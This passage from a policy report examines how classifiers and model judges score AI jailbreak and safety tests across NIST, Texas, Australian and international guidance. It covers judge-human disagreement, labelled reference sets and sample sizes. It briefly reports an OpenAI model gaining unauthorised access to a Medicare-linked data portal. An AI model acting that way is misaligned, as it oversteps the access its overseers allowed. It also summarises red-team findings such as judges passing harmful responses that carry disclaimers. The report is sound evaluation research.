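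NIST could reconcile these positions by letting testers choose their classifier but requiring them to report its errors. If every automated score had to come with the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, measured against human labels, testers could still use a keyword list, a trained model or a future judge model, but the figures would show how poorly the keyword list performs. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suggested something similar in its comments to NIST. It recommended concepts from measurement theory that don't favour a particular tool, including construct validity and test–retest reliability, which is how consistent results are when someone repeats the test.

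Such a rule would still involve choices that NIST has so far avoided, such as who is qualified to label a response and what happens when labellers disagree. But NIST makes such choices when it runs its own tests. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS) reports that in July 2026 the agency launched a programme that withholds test data from models until they are tested, starting with models that process both images and text. NIST's neutrality is a policy about its advice to others, and it could change that policy for classifier errors.

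### The revision, and credit in state law

NIST is updating version 1.0 of the framework (NIST, 2023), which is an opportunity to change its guidance on measurement. The only published instructions for the update, in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, are to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of the MEASURE items discussed here depends on those references, so the wording on measurement could stay the same. NIST also issued a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure, which might be a natural place for stricter advice on testing.

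NIST has not established how well the current version of the framework works. Its *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) left that evaluation to future work and encouraged organisations to assess for themselves whether the framework had helped them, so it is hard to know how many users of item 2.13 have ever checked a classifier.

The wording matters more where state law gives companies credit for following the framework. The clearest example is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The Act, which the state's attorney general enforces, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing systems to encourage self-harm or produce child sexual abuse material. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised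 framework. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through testing, including red-team testing.

Both defences depend on the company discovering the violation, which gives companies an unusual reason to worry about missed failures. A classifier that passes unsafe responses makes the test result look better but makes the company less likely to find the violation and qualify for a defence. The practical effect is limited because the prohibitions mostly depend on intent, and an ordinary jailbreak would rarely breach them.

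Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, provided a similar defence for companies that found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's framework or an equivalent. It dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. The legislature postponed it to June 2026 and then moved to replace it, so Texas is the safer example. Montana's 2025 law on computing requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to have a risk management policy that takes into account the framework or a comparable standard. Even without such a statute, a US court hearing a negligence claim can treat a voluntary standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

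The Texas statute leaves unclear what "substantially complies" means for a document made up of suggestions. A company that never checked its classifier could argue that it had followed most of the Profile and that the action on measurement error was optional. The attorney general could reply that a company relying on automated tests had skipped the one action that would have shown whether those tests worked. The attorney general's argument seems stronger. Because the statute refers to the most recent version of the Profile, NIST could largely settle the question by rewriting that action, without Texas having to amend its law.

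## What Australia's guardrails say about testing

Australia's ten guardrails make up the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the federal government released in September 2024. Like NIST's framework, they create no new legal duties. Guardrail 4, on testing, is more specific than the framework about what an organisation should decide and write down before it releases an AI system, but it sets no reliability level for the classifier that scores the test.

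The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) covers the whole supply chain but focuses on deployers, which are most of the Australian businesses using AI. Suppose an energy company buys a chatbot from a software supplier to answer billing questions on its website. The energy company is the deployer, so it would be the one to follow guardrail 4.

### Guardrail 4, step by step

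Under Guardrail 4, organisations should "test AI models and systems to evaluate model performance" and monitor each system after deployment. The department's web page *The 10 guardrails* divides this into five steps.

The energy company first sets up a formal process for reviewing evidence that its systems meet their test requirements. It then writes acceptance criteria, the conditions under which it will treat a harm as adequately controlled. These should be "specific, objective and verifiable", and each should address at least one harm from the company's risk assessment. The company sets the thresholds. For instance, it might allow at most 2% of the chatbot's responses to adversarial messages to be unsafe. It records in a registry why it chose each criterion and considers it adequate.

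The company then writes a test plan that covers every criterion and names the methods, tools and metrics. It tests both the underlying model and the finished chatbot, using data that represent real use and were not part of the training data. Because the chatbot is based on a large language model, the plan should include adversarial testing such as red teaming. Testing takes place before deployment, which the person accountable for the chatbot has to authorise. After deployment, the company monitors whether the chatbot still meets the criteria and decides whether the risk justifies regular audits. The development team should not lead an audit, but the auditors apply the company's own audit criteria.

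The company therefore chooses the metric, the threshold, the test and the basis for the audit. However, Annex IV of the AI Act requires a provider to justify its metrics, and under guardrail 4 the company should explain why it considers its acceptance criteria adequate. It should also review the criteria regularly. It could use a review to raise its limit from 2% to 3% after a bad result, but the registry would show the change.

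### How far the guardrail covers scoring

Failure-First's memo objects that guardrail 4 does not define how to evaluate the results of a test. The memo is right that the standard leaves the scoring method open, but the objection is too harsh as a summary, because the guardrail includes an instruction for organisations to define their own evaluation method, with metrics and thresholds. Some of its instructions also affect scoring, whether or not the drafters had classifiers in mind.

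The most useful instruction is that evaluation processes should allow for several acceptable and unacceptable outputs. A company that relied on a list of refusal phrases would struggle to show that it had followed it, because such a list assumes that safe responses use a few set phrases. A company that used a model to judge responses would probably comply, even if the model was often wrong.

Under Australia's guardrails, the test report should contain detailed results for each test case. If these include the responses, a reviewer can rescore the whole test, which is far better than having only the five samples per evaluation in the EU's Code of Practice. The report should also analyse the root causes of any failures. The company has no similar instruction to read the responses that passed, so this analysis will tend to correct only responses wrongly marked as failures, as OpenAI's rereading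 of its self-harm test did.

Guardrail 4 calls for a check on the instrument only after deployment, when organisations should frequently evaluate whether their monitoring mechanisms still work. If the energy company uses the same classifier to monitor live conversations, it will eventually have to check the classifier, but only after using its results to approve the chatbot.

### Whether the 2025 guidance asks for more or less

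On 21 October 2025, the department published an update that condensed the ten guardrails into six practices and extended them to developers. The department's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) states that it incorporates all the practices in the 2024 standard, but it incorporates the testing practices only in outline.

| | Guardrail 4 (2024) | Practice 5, "Test and monitor" (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | Measurable and verifiable, with thresholds and written reasons | "Clear", reflecting the system's use and risks |
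| Test method | Plan naming methods, tools and metrics | Defined test methodologies |
| Test data | Representative of real use, not used in training | Documented |
| Red teaming | For any general-purpose system | An example of a safety evaluation for developers of general-purpose systems |
| Review | Of test results | Of test methods and results |
| Classifier error | Open | Open |

The newer guidance calls for less detail about the test itself and more review of the method. The 2024 text is a better basis for drafting acceptance criteria. The newer guidance also addresses its advice on red teaming to developers, so the energy company no longer has a direct instruction to include red teaming in its plan.

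For the classifier, the added review probably matters more than the lost detail. Under the guidance, organisations should now have a way to approve test methodologies for every system. For general-purpose systems and riskier uses, they should also get an independent review of the methods and results, although the reviewer can be internal. The guidance doesn't tell reviewers of a jailbreak test to ask how the responses were scored or whether anyone checked the scoring, though a competent reviewer would want to know both.

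Deployers should also ask their suppliers for test methodologies and results, and compare them with their own acceptance criteria. If the energy company's supplier reports that 1.5% of responses were unsafe, the company cannot tell whether this meets its 2% limit without knowing which judge the supplier used.

Perhaps few organisations get that far. The guidance cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29% had implemented the relevant practices.

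### From proposed guardrails to promised law

The department wrote the 2024 standard partly to show businesses what future legislation might require. At the time, the government was considering ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, and the first nine closely matched the voluntary ones. The tenth would have required conformity assessments, whereas the tenth voluntary guardrail concerns engagement with stakeholders. The voluntary standard therefore lacked the guardrail most likely to expose an unchecked classifier, which an assessor might have questioned.

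The mandatory version never became law. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended against it in an interim report, preferring existing laws that apply to any technology (White & Case, *Australian AI Update*). The government dropped the proposal that December in its National AI Plan (Region, 2025). The plan's section on risk, *Keep Australians safe*, leaves AI harms to existing agencies and regulators, and has a new AI Safety Institute test emerging capabilities and advise those bodies.

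The government changed course again in 2026. On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory" (Gadens, *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*). The government aims to pass them by early 2027, according to CommBank's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026). On 10 November, Albanese announced a regulator for companies that develop frontier models, with significant penalties for those that break its rules. These companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The announcement followed a June incident in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

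These measures were still proposals when White described them in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The requirements announced so far cover who evaluates a model, but not how the evaluator scores its responses. Guardrail 4 and the guidance that updated it therefore remain voluntary as of December 2026. General law still applies to companies that follow neither. For example, the 2025 guidance notes that consumer law prohibits misleading statements about an AI system's performance, which could include a safety rate based on a poor classifier.

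### "Must" and "should" for federal agencies

The federal government is firmer with its own agencies, which have a separate technical standard. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28* covers tests of safety, robustness and reliability. Agencies "must" measure response times and the use of computing resources under different loads. They must also test safety measures, including with incorrect or harmful inputs, and test the reliability of the system's output over long periods and in extreme conditions. The statement says only that they "should" carry out adversarial testing, which it describes as attempts to break security and privacy measures.

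An agency therefore has to measure how quickly its chatbot answers but can decide not to red-team it. It could still reasonably treat some jailbreak tests as compulsory, because a request for dangerous instructions is a harmful input even if it comes with a jailbreak. It would then have to score the responses, but Statement 28 sets no scoring method, pass mark or check on the classifier. "Reliability" here refers to the system's output, as it does in item 2.5 of NIST's framework, so an agency could meet all the compulsory criteria by checking responses against a list of refusal phrases.

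### The Network's advice on validating a judge

The closest thing to Australian guidance on scoring is the July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Australia's AI Safety Institute contributed to it, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources says it is meant to help third-party evaluators and others who assess models for governments and businesses.

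The Network advises validating automated scoring in general, and model judges in particular, against human judgements. It repeats this advice for scanners, which are language models that search test transcripts for behaviour such as cheating. It also suggests using keyword matching to find refusals when there are too many transcripts to read, but in that passage it asks for validation only of the scanners. This is odd, because keyword matching is usually less accurate than scanners.

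The figures in the guidance describe how to divide test items between adjusting a method and measuring its success, and none of them is a pass mark. It allots two to five items to first experiments, 70–80% to adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% to measuring the final result. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

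The split is meant for prompts given to the model under test, but an evaluator could also use it for a judge. With 400 human-labelled responses, the evaluator might adjust the judge's prompt on 320 and keep 80 for the final check. If the judge agreed with people on 72 of the 80, its measured agreement would be 90%, but with so few responses the 95% confidence interval would run from about 81% to 95%.

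The Network also recommends recording the model version, the provider, the version of the test code, the prompt templates and the scoring configuration. This is more specific than item 2.1 of NIST's framework. The glossary describes preregistration (agreeing on the approach before collecting data) as best practice for AI evaluations. An evaluator who preregistered the judge and its cutoff could not later choose a cutoff that makes the results look better.

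The Network only gives advice and does not certify evaluators. Its guidance excludes red-team tests and also propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. An ordinary count of unsafe responses is therefore outside its scope, even when nobody is attacking the model. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results either. The Network does not say what evaluators with little money should prioritise, and human labelling is an obvious thing for them to cut.

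### Where people and judges disagreed

The Network had already measured how often model judges disagree with people when it published this guidance. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which come from a joint exercise led by Singapore. Institutes from Australia and seven other members tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with up to 699 prompts per language. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people then labelled the responses.

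| Language | Disagreement between judge and people |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

Vij and colleagues conclude that the judge is a useful baseline but still needs human oversight. The higher figures are worse than they look because people found about 21% of responses unacceptable, averaged over both models, so a judge that accepted everything would have disagreed with them just as often. Unless failures were much more common in Japanese than on average, the judge was barely more useful in that language than automatic approval.

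The judge's most common mistake was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. One Telugu prompt asked how to run an advertising campaign with an unauthorised deepfake of a brand's spokesperson. A model gave step-by-step instructions with a short section on ethics at the end, and the judge accepted the response because of that section. In these cases the judge missed failures, whereas the keyword classifier in Failure-First's check mostly raised false alarms. A tester who replaces a keyword list with a model judge may therefore go from overstating a system's danger to understating it.

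The judge could also rely too heavily on exact wording. In one Malay jailbreak test, an attack counted as successful if the response included the word "backpropagation" (a method for training neural networks). The response discussed related ideas without using the word, and the judge did not flag it.

Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a failure, which a more accurate judge would not settle. In some cases in the Mandarin section, which Australia wrote with technical help from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, a model under attack revealed only the first letter of a user's name. The human annotator counted this as a successful attack, but the judge found it acceptable. Human evaluators also disagreed with one another. When a response repeated a password from the prompt, apparently by accident, the Chinese evaluator scored the attack as successful and the English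 evaluator did not.

The human labels also had weaknesses. Only one person labelled the Telugu responses, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. After feedback from this exercise, the organisers of the next one kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet, which suggests that the earlier annotators could see them. If so, the verdicts may have swayed the annotators, and their true disagreement with the judge was probably higher.

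That next exercise tested agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. People disagreed with one judge on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23% to 41%. These figures exclude some of the hardest cases, because the organisers left out tasks that the annotators could not assess. The agents behaved safely in only about 35% of tasks overall, so a judge that rated the agents unsafe every time would have disagreed with people on roughly 35% of tasks. Neither judge did better than that in its worst language.

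The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. The scoring instructions were part of the problem. The first version of the judges' prompt described only ways to fail, and the judges flagged some successful outcomes as failures until the organisers added descriptions of a pass. The judges also had to work out whether each task was malicious, and one request to move money out of stolen accounts was classed as benign. France's institute pointed out that the testers already knew which tasks were malicious, and tried asking the judge only what the agent had done.

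## Building and renewing the labelled set that checks a classifier

None of the EU, US or Australian texts specifies how to measure a classifier's error rates. To measure them, people label a set of responses, the classifier scores the same responses, and the tester compares the results. The error rates depend on the labellers' instructions and expertise and on the choice of responses, so a standard has to specify these before it can set a pass mark.

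### Writing down what counts as a failure

The labellers and the classifier need the same written definition of a failure. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) used a definition that had labellers record first the category of harm, such as self-harm or hate, and then its severity. Suicide statistics and resources for victims counted as low severity and therefore safe. Because labellers recorded the two separately, the researchers could later change the policy and work out the new verdicts without having the responses relabelled.

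Most of the drafting effort should go into the awkward cases. A standard could use rules like these.

| Response | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Partial compliance | Failure if the part supplied is harmful by itself |
| Harmful content with a disclaimer | Failure, wherever the disclaimer appears |
| Wrong but dangerous answer | Failure, with a separate note on whether it would work |
| Helpful answer to a harmless request | Not a failure, and left out of the attack success rate |
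| Incoherent, cut-off or empty output | Unscorable, with the number reported |

The five-level scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows where the line on partial compliance might fall. A response counts as safe at level 2, where the model seems to engage but redirects the user or avoids direct compliance, and as harmful at level 3, where it gives some relevant information with significant caveats or gaps. Level 4 is compliance with reservations, and level 5 is compliance without them.

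Wrong answers are harder to label. The same scale counts instructions that would not work, so it measures the model's willingness to help an attacker, whereas a rule that counted only working instructions would measure how much help the attacker got. Both measures are reasonable, but a classifier built for one will look inaccurate against labels made for the other. Some wrong answers, such as a mistaken dose, are dangerous because they are wrong.

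Harmless requests and unscorable output need their own categories, because a classifier without them has to assign these responses to categories that don't fit. When Failure-First audited 20 verdicts by the small judge model qwen3:1.7b, 17 were wrong, and ten of those errors were benign or incoherent responses labelled as partial compliance.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint paper from the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, gives advice on writing such definitions. Each category should have examples that fit it and examples that don't, and an "other" category can catch types of response that nobody anticipated. Anything that affects the meaning of a score should go in the definition, not in the surrounding prompt, so that people and the judge work from the same text. In the paper's example on refusals, the judge read whole transcripts because a model can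 refuse at first and comply later.

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* from IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, recommends keeping scales as simple as possible because people struggle to apply complex ones consistently, so more categories aren't always better.

### Choosing labellers and settling their disagreements

At least two people should label each response independently, without seeing the classifier's verdict, and a third should decide when they disagree. A short entrance test can check whether labellers understand the definition. *A Coin Flip for Safety* required outside labellers to pass a quiz of ten examples. The researchers then reviewed 90 of their labels and agreed with 95%. That is reassuring, although with only 90 labels the true agreement rate could be from about 88% to 98%.

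The expertise labellers need depends on the harm. General labellers can recognise a threat, but judging biological content takes a biologist. Personal experience can also matter. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories of harm close to their own disability. The four annotators ranked the categories in almost the same order, but their median scores for harmfulness ranged from 2 to 4. A different panel would therefore have produced a different failure rate from the same material, so a test report should describe the panel.

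A standard should forbid testers from dropping the responses on which labellers disagree. In *DisaBench*, a fifth rater decided 143 disputed cases and found 57 of them (40%) harmful, which raised the overall rate of harmful responses from 17.5% on the agreed cases alone to 23.6%. Disputed responses are also likely to be the hardest to classify, so removing them makes a classifier look more accurate than it is. Testers should report the classifier's error rates with and without them.

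### Choosing the responses

The labelled responses should come from the system being tested, under the same attacks the test uses. A judge's published accuracy on other responses is a poor substitute. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of one small model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger model's. Both sets had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so the difference isn't due to one model failing more often.

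The researchers also raised the judges' average accuracy from under 60% to 70% by keeping only the 41 requests whose responses were easiest to judge. This helps when comparing attacks, but in a safety test it would remove the subtler harms. A standard should not let a provider improve its classifier's record this way.

Labellers need to see the original request as well as the response. For an agent, they need the full instructions it received, because they can't tell whether it cheated on a task without knowing what the task allowed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) makes the same point about model judges.

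The sample must include responses that the classifier passed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared the verdicts of its judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human labels on 100 responses the judge had flagged and 100 it had passed. The judge matched the human labels on 93% of them. Of its 14 errors, 13 were failures it had passed, and checking only the flagged responses would have missed them.

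The paper calls the resulting underestimate mild, but its size depends on how many responses the judge passed in the full test. Suppose the judge flagged 100 of 1,000 responses. Of those, 99 would be real failures, but so would 13% of the 900 it passed, or about 117. The judge would have caught 99 of 216 failures, a sensitivity of 46%, whereas the balanced sample alone would give 88%. A report on a balanced sample therefore has to give the number of flagged and passed responses in the whole test, so that readers can weight the two halves correctly.

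The opposite problem is a sample with too few safe responses. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge with two experts at identifying harmful responses from AI counsellors. It reports that the judge had a precision of 93.8% and a sensitivity of 91.5% against the first expert. These figures imply that this expert found 82 responses harmful and only nine safe, and that the judge wrongly flagged five of the nine. The second expert found 23 responses safe, and the judge flagged 14 of them. The study is therefore good evidence that the judge catches harmful responses, but very weak evidence that it can recognise safe ones.

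The tester must keep the reference set apart from any data used to write the judge's prompt, choose its cutoff or train it. Variations of one request should all go in one set or the other, because they can produce nearly identical responses.

### How many labelled responses are enough

If a classifier's true sensitivity is *s*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent failures is *s*ⁿ. For a sensitivity of 95% and 59 failures, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Catching all 59 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the sensitivity is at least 95%. Showing a sensitivity of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 failures and no misses. If the standard allows some misses, the labelled set needs more failures.

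| Misses allowed | Failures needed to show 90% | To show 95% | To show 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The same numbers apply to specificity, with safe responses in place of failures and false flags in place of misses.

A larger set may be a better choice for the provider than the smallest one. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 99% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 failures, but about an 87% chance of missing no more than two of 124. The provider has to choose a row before labelling begins, because anyone who can keep adding responses until the classifier passes will probably get a pass eventually.

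These are numbers of failures, and failures may be rare. If 2% of responses are unsafe, a random sample needs about 2,950 responses to yield 59 unsafe ones. The tester can save effort by labelling all the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 140 of 1,000 responses, including 45 real failures, and passed 860. If labellers read 299 of the passed responses and found nothing unsafe, they could conclude that fewer than 1% of the 860, or about nine, were missed failures. The 439 labels would then show that sensitivity is at least about 84%, which is well short of showing 95%.

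A tester can also write artificial failures, which *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* allows when a category is rare. These are useful for finding weaknesses, but they should not count towards the 59 because they may be easier or harder to classify than the system's real failures.

Reporting separate results for each combination of language and attack multiplies the number of labelled failures needed. Five languages and four attacks make 20 combinations, which would need 1,180 labelled failures at 59 each. A standard could require the full number for the whole test and for any group on which the provider makes a separate claim, with smaller checks for other groups. A pooled figure alone would be risky because, in the Network's joint exercise, the judge's labels differed from people's on 15% of responses in Telugu but no more than 5% in English.

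Errors in the labels also limit what the check can show. If 5% of the responses labelled as failures are really safe, even a perfect classifier has only a 5% chance of agreeing with all 59 labels. Labellers therefore need to recheck disputed cases. But if they recheck only the responses on which the classifier disagreed with them, they will correct the errors that lower its score and miss the errors it shares with them. The tester should mix these responses with others and hide the verdicts from the labellers.

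Official guidance can get this arithmetic wrong. According to a footnote in IMDA's kit, detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. The correct number is about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would give only 63% confidence. A standard should print its formula next to its numbers so readers can check them.

Failure-First now requires a human audit of at least 20 responses whenever it changes its classifier. A sample that size was enough to expose a judge that got 17 of 20 wrong, but it is far too small to approve a good one. If 5% of responses are failures, a random sample of 20 will contain one on average, and even catching 20 out of 20 real failures would show only that the classifier's sensitivity is at least 86%.

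### If people disagree about harm

The procedure assumes that each response has a correct label. But if careful people disagree about whether a response is harmful, a classifier's "error rate" may only measure how often it disagrees with whoever did the labelling. Agreement between human labellers varies widely across safety studies.

| Study | Labellers' task | Agreement between people (Cohen's kappa) |
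|---|---|---|
| *DisaBench* | Decide whether a response is harmful to disabled people | 0.31 on average, from 0.10 to 0.72 |
| *Chain of Risk* (2026) | Rate how unsafe a model's written reasoning is | 0.62 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) | Decide whether a response breaks one named rule | 0.76 |

Agreement of 0.31 leaves a tester little to check a classifier against. Asking labellers a narrower question may help. *EUDAIMONIA* gave each labeller a response and the specific violation to look for, and pairs of labellers agreed 88.9% of the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in subject, labellers and material, and *EUDAIMONIA* had only three pairs labelling 30 responses each. Still, "does this response give a working method for bypassing the lock?" is easier to answer consistently than "is this response harmful?"

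Narrow questions leave out harms the drafter did not think of, and an expert could follow the rule while believing it gives the wrong answer.

A second reply is to use graded labels. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) draws on a set of AI-generated images that trained raters marked safe or unsafe according to guidelines, and that a demographically varied crowd scored from 0 to 4 for harm. A standard could use the trained raters' labels for its pass mark and the crowd's scores to show which verdicts are contentious. Graded labels also distinguish near misses from opposite verdicts. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, giving partial credit for near misses raised the kappa between judge and people from 0.59 to 0.71 on misinformation. Some of this rise is automatic, since partial credit can only reduce the weight of a disagreement, but most other categories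 hardly changed. This suggests that many of the disagreements over misinformation were about degree.

The most thorough way to handle disagreement between labellers is to record it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why labels differ. Labellers may interpret the task differently, lose concentration, or think that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable but have to pick one. The usual practice of collecting a single label hides the third case. Two labellers who are equally unsure can pick opposite answers by habit, and an LLM judge with the same habit as the majority will look accurate.

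The paper proposes letting labellers select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for cases where both answers apply. The tester then decides what share of labellers must see a response as possibly harmful before it counts as a failure. In an experiment with five commercial models judging toxic comments, the judge that looked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for this ambiguity. The paper rightly treats the cutoff as a policy decision. A regulator worried about missed failures might count a response as a failure if a quarter of labellers found it possibly harmful, while one worried about excessive refusals might require half.

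The objection is therefore strong for some harms and weak for others. It does not excuse a classifier that mistakes a plain refusal for help with making a weapon. For contested harms, the standard should require the tester to measure human agreement first and publish it beside the classifier's results. Where agreement is poor even with a narrower definition, the tester should report a range of failure rates, one for each reasonable way of settling the disputes.

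### Stress tests

A judge that agrees with people on a fixed set may still change its verdict when a response is laid out differently. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a RAND project, provides free software to test this. The software rewrites responses whose labels are known. Some rewrites turn a safe response into an unsafe one, or the reverse, and should change the verdict. Others alter only the spacing, wording or length, so the verdict should stay the same. The software also submits identical responses repeatedly to check whether the verdict varies.

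None of the four judges tested was reliable on all four benchmarks. On HarmBench, the judges on average gave the expected verdict on 50% to 62% of responses with altered spacing or indentation, and on 72% of paraphrases. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety, layout changes reduced accuracy less. The judges did worst there on rewrites that should have changed the verdict, getting only half of them right.

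On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, the judges made different kinds of mistake.

| Judge | Violations missed | Acceptable transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.3% | 6.3% |

The best panel of three judges did no better than GPT-4o alone. Each percentage in the table is based on only 16 transcripts, so the difference between Opus, which missed five violations, and GPT-4o, which missed two, could easily be chance. The other benchmarks used similarly small samples. The scores also compare each verdict with the expected label, so a judge that was wrong about the original response and gave the rewrite the same verdict would seem to lose marks for inconsistency. A standard should instead require a measure of how often the verdict changes between the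 original and the rewrite.

Automatic rewriting needs supervision too. A reviewer had to edit 14 of the 16 agent transcripts that were supposed to contain violations, mainly because the rewriting model tended not to produce harmful transcripts.

Another stress test changes the definition of a failure while keeping the responses the same. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges a standard safety policy and then altered it. One variant classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed even neutral information on a sensitive subject as unsafe. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. When the researchers removed the definition, accuracy stayed almost the same.

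The judges could sometimes follow an unfamiliar rule. Most of them classified texts about sport correctly when the policy defined only ball sports as unsafe. The judges also changed more than twice as many verdicts under the altered policies when the researchers called the two answers "1" and "2" and did not mention safety. This suggests that the judges could apply the policies but defaulted to the meaning of safety learned in training.

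This is a serious problem for any standard that relies on a written definition. A tester could write careful rules on disclaimers and wrong answers, paste them into the judge's prompt, and still get verdicts based on the model developer's rules. High agreement with people would not reveal this if most responses were easy to judge, and the study found no consistent link between a judge's accuracy and how well it followed a changed policy. The main results concern users' prompts, but the study found the same pattern for responses. Testers can check for the problem by picking cases where the standard's definition departs from common practice and seeing whether the verdicts follow the definition. If they don't, giving the categories neutral names is easy to try.

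The same study tested whether judges use background information. Adding a short explanation to 194 English prompts built around slang and events from after July 2024 raised the judges' average F-score by 0.06. One judge gained 0.09 and another got slightly worse. In the other four languages, explanations of regional terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because the judges could already interpret the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. Explanations can therefore help a judge classify prompts that contain new slang, but testers have to check that the particular judge benefits.

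### When to check the classifier again

A validation result applies to one combination of judge, prompt, target system and test. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* advises repeating the whole validation when the judge model changes, because models may respond differently to the same prompt and definition. The same rule should apply to prompts, because Zhang found that rewording alone can move a result by 20 points. A standard could list which changes trigger revalidation and what work each requires.

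| Change | What the tester should do |
|---|---|
| New judge version, prompt or cutoff | Rescore the reference set and repeat the stress tests |
| New target model, or new system prompt or safeguards | Label new responses from the changed system |
| New language | Label new responses, using fluent speakers |
| New type of attack | Label new responses to that attack, including passed ones |
| New definition of a failure | Relabel the affected responses and test whether the judge follows the change |

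The first row requires little work because the human labels remain valid. The others require more, and providers will be tempted to describe a new model as a minor update. Small changes are worth including because, in the experiment described earlier, a few added lines of safety instructions made the keyword classifier less accurate. A new target model from the same family as the judge needs particular care, since judges sometimes rate output from similar models more favourably.

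Companies can update a commercial model without notice, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider. A tester who uses a judge over the internet should therefore rescore a fixed part of the reference set before each test and investigate if the verdicts have changed.

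The reference set also becomes less useful over time. Each time a tester adjusts a prompt after seeing the results, the set becomes a little more like tuning data, and publishing it allows developers to train on it. A standard could require the tester to replace part of the set at every revalidation and add fresh responses at least once a year, even if nothing on the list has changed.

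## Choosing a measure of reliability and a pass mark

A labelled set shows how often a classifier is wrong. To decide whether that error rate is acceptable, a standard needs a measure of reliability and a pass mark. Failure-First suggests both in its memo, as part of five proposals for regulators and standards bodies.

1. A classifier used for safety-critical tests should reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.60 against a validated reference standard.
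2. Test reports should disclose the classifier's false positive and false negative rates, separately for each model family where they differ.
3. Safety claims in a conformity assessment should rest on at least two independent scoring methods. If kappa between the methods is below 0.40, the claim counts as unreliable until someone resolves the difference.
4. The conformity file should describe the scoring method, its known limitations and its measured reliability.
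5. Keyword scoring should not be the sole basis for safety claims about a high-risk system, though testers may use it for screening.

The proposals on disclosure and documentation are easy to support, provided the standard specifies the denominator for each error rate. The pass mark for kappa, the two-method rule and the keyword ban are harder to defend.

### How kappa changes with the failure rate

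*Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the formula for kappa as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater used each label as often as before, but at random.

In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the classifier had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so it agreed with the true labels on 90% of responses. Real failures made up 5% of the responses, and the classifier flagged 14% of all responses. Chance agreement is therefore 0.05 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.824, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824), or 0.43, which is below the memo's pass mark. If half the responses were failures, chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and the same classifier's kappa would rise to 0.80, well above the mark.

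| Real failures in the set | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|
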